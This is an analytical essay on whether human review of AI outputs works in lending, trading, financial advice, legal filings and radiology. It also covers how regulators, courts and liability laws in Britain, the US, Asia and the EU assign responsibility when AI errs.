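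If the shopper had to approve every carton of milk, the agent would save her little time, and she would soon approve purchases without looking. She could instead let it spend up to £80 a week at two named supermarkets and require it to ask her about anything else. Like a trading limit, this caps the loss but doesn't prevent mistakes. The agent could still spend the £80 on food she is allergic to. Breeden said that regulators and the industry have yet to settle how people should consent to a series of transactions and who is liable when one is wrong or fraudulent.

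The Bank's AI Consortium, a panel from banks, technology companies and universities, had raised similar doubts. At its February meeting, members said that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms move agents from back-office work to dealing with the market. One member thought that the number and types of errors could become hard to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms might need to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* that older ways of validating and controlling models were under the same strain.

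According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members observed in June that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, though this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates unusual events or bad data to see how its system fails. They also discussed strict boundaries between what a language model proposes and what other software lets it do. For example, an agent could propose any payment, but ordinary code would block transfers to any account the customer had never used.

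The minutes record opinions, not error rates, and many of the members work for companies that would save money if they needed fewer reviewers. Still, the experiments on heart sounds and mammograms give independent reasons to doubt that a reviewer always helps. Wargaming, like other testing, does not check individual transactions, so it works best alongside limits that apply to every transaction.

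Securities regulators also no longer treat human approval of each output as the only model of oversight. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate most of the world's securities markets, published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. The law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes it as non-binding and says it covers everything from older machine learning to AI agents. According to ipushpull's *Regulation & governance*, a software vendor's guide, the toolkit distinguishes four levels of oversight: human in control, in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. Supervisors are supposed to determine which level applies to each of a firm's uses of AI.

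The fourth level covers systems that run without a person watching them. The toolkit's main practical benefit may be that a firm has to admit when it uses one. A broker that describes its trading agent as having a human in the loop would need to show who approves the orders. If nobody does, the supervisor can ask about limits and shut-off controls instead.

### Making a named manager accountable

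If people can't approve every action, regulators can hold a particular manager accountable for the whole process. Breeden said that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" may be necessary. Britain already has a basis for such a framework in its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which it introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most other financial firms.

Under this regime, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under separate British guidance on model risk, large banks should make a senior manager responsible for how they manage their models.

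This kind of accountability puts pressure on the person who can change the process. A loan officer with 300 files a day cannot hire a colleague, redesign the summary or delay a launch, but the head of lending can do all three. She also has a reason to find out whether review works, because a regulator may later ask what she knew, and an overworked junior employee's signature would be a poor answer.

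Regulators do use these powers, though slowly. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the main supplier was ready. The case involved no AI, but a manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without testing them could be in a similar position.

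It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps for a system nobody can fully predict. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI. Without an answer, cautious managers may keep a human reviewer mainly to show they did something.

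The main objection to this approach is that it protects individual customers less well. A manager can take every reasonable step and still run a system that wrongly refuses some people, and her diligence doesn't help them. Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 applicants a year, 500 of them wrongly. The reviewer from the earlier worked example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, would reverse 300 of the 500 wrongful refusals. She would also grant 975 loans that the bank should have refused. A manager accountable for overall results could reasonably end the review, and those 300 people would then stay wrongly refused.

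Letting applicants ask for a review would recover some of that protection. If a quarter of the wrongly refused applicants appealed, along with 5% of those rightly refused, the reviewer would see 1,100 cases, 125 of them mistakes. That is an error rate of about 11%, above the 7.7% at which her review starts to reduce the number of errors. She would correct 75 refusals and wrongly reverse about 49, and would read about a twentieth as many files.

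But 425 wrong refusals would still stand, mostly because the applicants never appealed. Accountability for managers therefore works better with specific refusal notices, which help people see that they have grounds to appeal. This accountability is a stronger replacement for sign-off in trading than in lending, because a trading firm bears most of the loss from its own bad orders, while a wrong refusal may cost a bank very little.

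### Advice in Singapore, Hong Kong, Britain and the United States

Financial advice falls between lending and trading in how easily a person can review it. An adviser usually has time to check a recommendation, but a chatbot can talk to thousands of clients at once. Regulators disagree about whether a person must read the chatbot's answers before clients see them.

| Regulator | What it asks for | Is approval of each AI output required? |
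|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Accountability for AI decisions, and a way for customers to ask for a review | No general requirement |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority (banks) | A human in the loop early in the use of customer-facing generative AI | Expected at that stage |
| Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission | Extra controls on language models that help give investment advice | Yes, for investment advice, recommendations and research |
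| British regulators | Compliance with existing rules, and accountable senior managers | No general requirement |
| FINRA (US brokers) | Supervision under existing rules | For most material aimed at many retail investors |

Hong Kong's securities regulator has the strictest rule. In a November 2024 circular, it classed investment advice from language models as high-risk and said it expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. This largely rules out chatbots that recommend shares when no staff are available to check the advice. In August 2024, Hong Kong's banking regulator asked for a human in the loop during the early stage of deployment, which leaves room for less review as evidence builds up.

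Singapore's 2018 principles hold firms responsible for AI they buy as well as AI they build. In November 2025 its regulator proposed more detailed guidelines that would require firms to judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The last factor resembles the OCC's "transfer of agency". A model that drafts notes for an adviser could get lighter controls than one whose recommendations go straight to clients.

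Britain has no general rule requiring a person to sign off on AI advice. The Financial Conduct Authority relies on duties that apply whatever technology a firm uses, including a duty to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Data-protection law also lets people contest a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement and have a person intervene.

In the United States, FINRA told brokers in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A firm must supervise its use and is responsible for what it tells customers, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. Investment advisers are regulated by the SEC or a state, not FINRA, and have a fiduciary duty to put their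 clients' interests first.

The American rules on communications do not fit chatbots well. A principal must usually approve material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, but firms can review only a risk-based sample of letters and messages sent to fewer people. If a chatbot writes a different answer for each of 10,000 customers, its answers may count as 10,000 individual messages. A firm might therefore have to approve a brochure in advance but not the chatbot's replies, even though the same fault could appear in thousands of them.

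Brokers must also have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, and it matters who reviews the recommendation. Suppose a retired teacher tells her broker that she will need $40,000 next year for a new roof. AI software takes notes at the meeting, leaves out the roof, and recommends putting her savings into a five-year product that charges 7% for early withdrawals. Withdrawing the $40,000 would cost her $2,800.

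The broker was in the room and may remember the roof when she reads the recommendation. A supervisor who reviews the file a week later will find that the notes and the recommendation match. The firm could ask the teacher to correct the notes before anyone makes a recommendation, which would give the supervisor a more reliable file to check.

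## Who is liable for an output a professional approved

In the example of the retired teacher, software left her new roof out of the notes, and she ended up with a product that costs $2,800 to leave early. A supervisor can prevent that mistake by checking the notes with her before he signs the file. If the mistake goes through, his signature identifies someone to hold responsible, even if he never opened the file. A firm that mainly wants somebody to blame can therefore be content with a review that doesn't catch mistakes.

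### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame even if she had little control over what it did. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, although the operators could not see the fault from the control room and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

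In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had looked down just before the crash, but Uber had designed her job, which consisted of watching a car drive itself.

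Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known about the fault. By the time newspapers reported the fault, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer's software. Elish thinks misplaced blame is most likely straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly.

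Elish was writing about public blame, but something similar can happen in court. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decision to doctors. If other courts agree, such clauses will protect developers whether or not a doctor could have spotted the fault.

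Personal liability can give a reviewer a reason to check, which is the usual argument for it, but it cannot give her more time or better information. A pharmacist who could lose her licence over a wrong dose will look harder than one who could not. Fear of a lawsuit does not, however, make a doctor with 96 seconds per recommendation better able to find a missing kidney test. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in the same way.

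### What lawyers must verify

Legal practice is a good test of the reply because lawyers were personally responsible for their court filings long before AI. The opposing side also has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing that law. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' ordinary duties to generative AI. According to Vaquill, a legal-data company, the amount of checking required under the opinion depends on the tool and the task, and managing lawyers must set clear policies. Some courts have gone further. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions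 a rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements once the court began asking questions. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'," a line that appeals courts now quote to lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). LoDuca's signature gave the court someone to punish, but it did not keep the fake cases out of the filing.

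### The count of fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases when the ABA Journal interviewed him in November 2026 (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, when the article was published. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

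Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill analysed the database in October, when it held 2,184 cases, and found that US cases involving lawyers had risen from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The United Kingdom has far fewer cases. A barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

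These figures are not an error rate. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover every fake citation, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and checked properly. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

Penalties vary widely. The median among American lawyers who had to pay something was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed his false citations, after already ending the case over them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Massachusetts judge removed a lawyer from an insurance case and made him pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). An Ontario lawyer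 had to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

Lawyers who admit the problem early tend to receive lighter penalties. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges said a lighter penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing. Leniency for early disclosure gives lawyers a reason to admit errors, which helps the court, but it rewards what they do after the first check has failed.

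### Why errors that are easy to check get through

Part of the explanation may be that checking costs a lawyer more than the average fine she risks by not checking. Suppose checking 20 citations takes an hour and her time is worth $300 an hour. If an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake case, and the court notices half of the fakes, a $3,000 fine costs her $75 per brief on average. The total penalty, including lost clients and embarrassment, would have to reach $12,000 before checking was worth her time. If a better model cut the chance of a fake to 0.5%, the penalty would have to reach $120,000. These numbers are invented, but better software can weaken a reviewer's reason to check in this way even as it reduces errors.

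Lawyers also often sign work that someone else has done. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Sparing him seems fair, but if courts regularly excuse lawyers who see a brief too late to check it, those lawyers have less reason to insist on seeing it sooner.

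AI tools built for legal research can hallucinate, though some lawyers assume the tools have already checked their output. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. They have probably improved since. But in April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's AI tool CoCounsel, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal supplier sponsors the product.

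Knowing the rules does not guarantee a proper check either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written its own AI policy and trained over 200 staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The only useful check would have been to read the decisions. The court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

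The client often bears the risk. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that a lawyer submitted police testimony invented by ChatGPT. A fine may prompt the lawyer to read the trial record in future, but it does not help a prisoner whose appeal has lost credibility.

Fake cases are also the easiest mistakes to find. Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, matches different errors with the checks that catch them:

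| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation lookup |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| Another court has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| The brief gives away a point the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks summarises research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points unnecessarily, drop strong arguments from earlier filings or rely on decisions that courts have set aside. A lookup tool would pass a brief with all three faults. The fall in fake citations is therefore progress on one kind of error, but may be little evidence of progress on the harder ones.

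Personal liability has not been enough to stop lawyers from citing fake cases, even though looking up a case is quick and opposing lawyers look for mistakes. It may still have prevented many more fake citations, which would not appear in the database if lawyers caught them before filing. Medicine is a harder test of liability, because a doctor usually has no opponent searching her work for mistakes, and checking a long diagnostic summary takes far longer than looking up a case.

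### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrides AI

Liability can also change which mistakes a reviewer tries to avoid. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with two invented malpractice cases. 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers recruited ordinary people, as a court would, and randomly assigned them to five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI. The others varied whether the AI had agreed with the radiologist and whether participants learned how often it was wrong.

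These are the results for three versions of the brain-bleed case, as reported by Nonalgorithmic.

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |
| The same, and half of the AI's flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. With about 130 people in each group, the true effect of the AI's flag could be from about 5 to 28 percentage points, so jurors almost certainly held the flag against her, but the size of the penalty is uncertain. The false-alarm figure removed the penalty, and the remaining difference between 48.8% and 56.3% could be due to chance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

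An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, also found that people judged doctors who had accepted an AI's advice less harshly. These findings may not apply in countries where judges rely on court-appointed experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) set out to test this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Reading a short case is also different from sitting through a trial, where the radiologist's lawyer would explain why she disagreed with the AI.

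If real jurors behave the same way, radiologists have a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 20 flags, of which 18 are false alarms and two are real bleeds. The 18 patients avoid needless tests and have no reason to sue, while the other two may sue her. She could avoid both lawsuits by dismissing nothing, but then she would not catch the AI's false alarms. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which means more scans, higher costs and anxious patients. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists and found that about a third were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

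In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether a different workflow would protect the radiologist. They had 282 people read about another brain bleed that the radiologist missed and an AI correctly flagged. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it.

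When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had read it twice. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would still protect a radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed.

The second study gives hospitals a legal reason, but not a medical one, to make radiologists judge scans before seeing the AI's answer. Jurors were judging how careful the radiologist seemed, and the outcome was the same in both versions. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first did not catch more of the AI's errors. Unless a hospital measures whether the first reading improves accuracy, it could double the reading time for a routine that makes radiologists seem more careful to jurors but does little for patients.

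### Utah's draft and California's veto

Under the draft law that Utah published in November 2026, neither using AI nor declining to use it would count as negligence by itself, according to Nonalgorithmic. If a clinician acted on an AI output that turned out to be wrong, the court would presume that she had met the standard of care, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by proving that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error.

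This is a sensible answer to the moral crumple zone, because it ties her liability to what she could have known. But it is hard to decide what was "reasonably detectable". Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy recorded on page 140 of the file. Nothing on the summary screen would reveal the omission, so the presumption seems to protect a doctor who read only the summary. A jury might still decide that a reasonable doctor would have asked the patient. Until juries settle such questions, she has a clear reason to read the summary but less reason to check it against the file.

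The presumption also favours doctors who follow the AI. It would protect a radiologist who accepted a wrong result, while one who overrode a correct result could rely only on the general rule that declining to use AI is not negligence. Mock jurors already penalise overriding a correct result more than accepting a wrong one, so the draft could increase the pressure to defer to the AI.

The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer from claims over how they chose, configured or monitored the system. The draft is stricter with systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. Anyone who controls such a system could be sued for malpractice as if they were a health-care provider. Controllers would include the developer and anyone with formal or practical power to install the system, change its settings or switch it off. An injured patient could recover the full amount from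 any one of them. The state could not waive malpractice liability in a pilot agreement. A hospital that adjusts the settings might count as a controller, so it would have good reason to ask how the developer intends to share the cost.

California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 30 September 2026, would have barred retaliation against clinicians for overriding clinical decision support. A separate provision would have made it harder to shift blame to a clinician by limiting the defence that she should have overridden a faulty output. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom objected to the retaliation provision because the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions of clinical standards. His message did not mention the provision on blame. His objection is reasonable, since a labour official is poorly placed to judge whether a doctor was right about a CT scan, but it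 supports giving those decisions to someone else rather than dropping the protection.

The American Medical Association wants to go further than Utah. In November 2026 it called for laws that would shield physicians from liability when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants developers to carry enough insurance, and it wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible when they require staff to use a product that causes harm. This last proposal is the strongest, because a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has little control over its risks. A broad shield is harder to justify, because if "as intended" covered doctors who approved outputs without reading them, they would lose one of their main reasons to review them.

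### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union is putting more of the liability on developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective product must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Even that can be difficult with AI, because the patient cannot see how the system works. Bauer notes that the directive therefore adds duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, which is easier if it kept good records of its testing.

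Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient because someone else contributed to the harm. If software recommends ten times the right dose and a pharmacist approves it, her failure does not shrink the patient's claim against the developer. This removes much of the legal value of a clause that leaves the final decision to a professional, at least in claims under the directive. The pharmacist and her hospital may still be liable under national law, and the developer may be able to recover some of the money from them.

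The directive applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so older software stays under the previous rules. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so the plumber whose bank misread his income could not use it to claim for the business he lost.

A liability rule also does little for an injured patient if the defendant cannot pay. Bauer points out that insurers began excluding generative AI from some cover in January 2026. One serious claim might bankrupt a small developer without insurance, leaving the patient to pursue the hospital or the doctor. The compulsory insurance the AMA calls for would help, whatever one thinks of its proposed shield.

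### How each rule changes incentives

The rules differ most in whom they encourage to act.

| Rule | Reviewer | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers answer for what they sign | Check every citation | Set policies, though courts may spare the firm | Little direct pressure |
| Malpractice claims decided by jurors | Follow the AI's flags, or record an independent reading first | Collect data on false alarms | Leave the final decision to the doctor in the licence |
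| Utah's presumption for clinicians | Read what the screen shows | Choose and monitor tools carefully | Fix errors that clinicians cannot see |
| Utah's rule for systems that act first | No review beforehand | Avoid becoming a controller, or manage the risk | Test as carefully as a provider would |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Override when the evidence supports it | Stop punishing disagreement | Rely less on blaming the clinician |
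| EU product liability | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Prevent defects and keep evidence |

A common principle in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, so it makes sense to hold her responsible for citing a fake one. Pharmacists can't easily discover that an update has made the software misread the weights of small children, but the developer could find out by testing the update. If a doctor misses a failing kidney because she has 300 recommendations to approve that day, the clinic could have prevented the error by giving her fewer. Holding only the doctor liable would leave the clinic free to give her replacement the same workload. Britain's rules for senior managers in finance apply similar reasoning.
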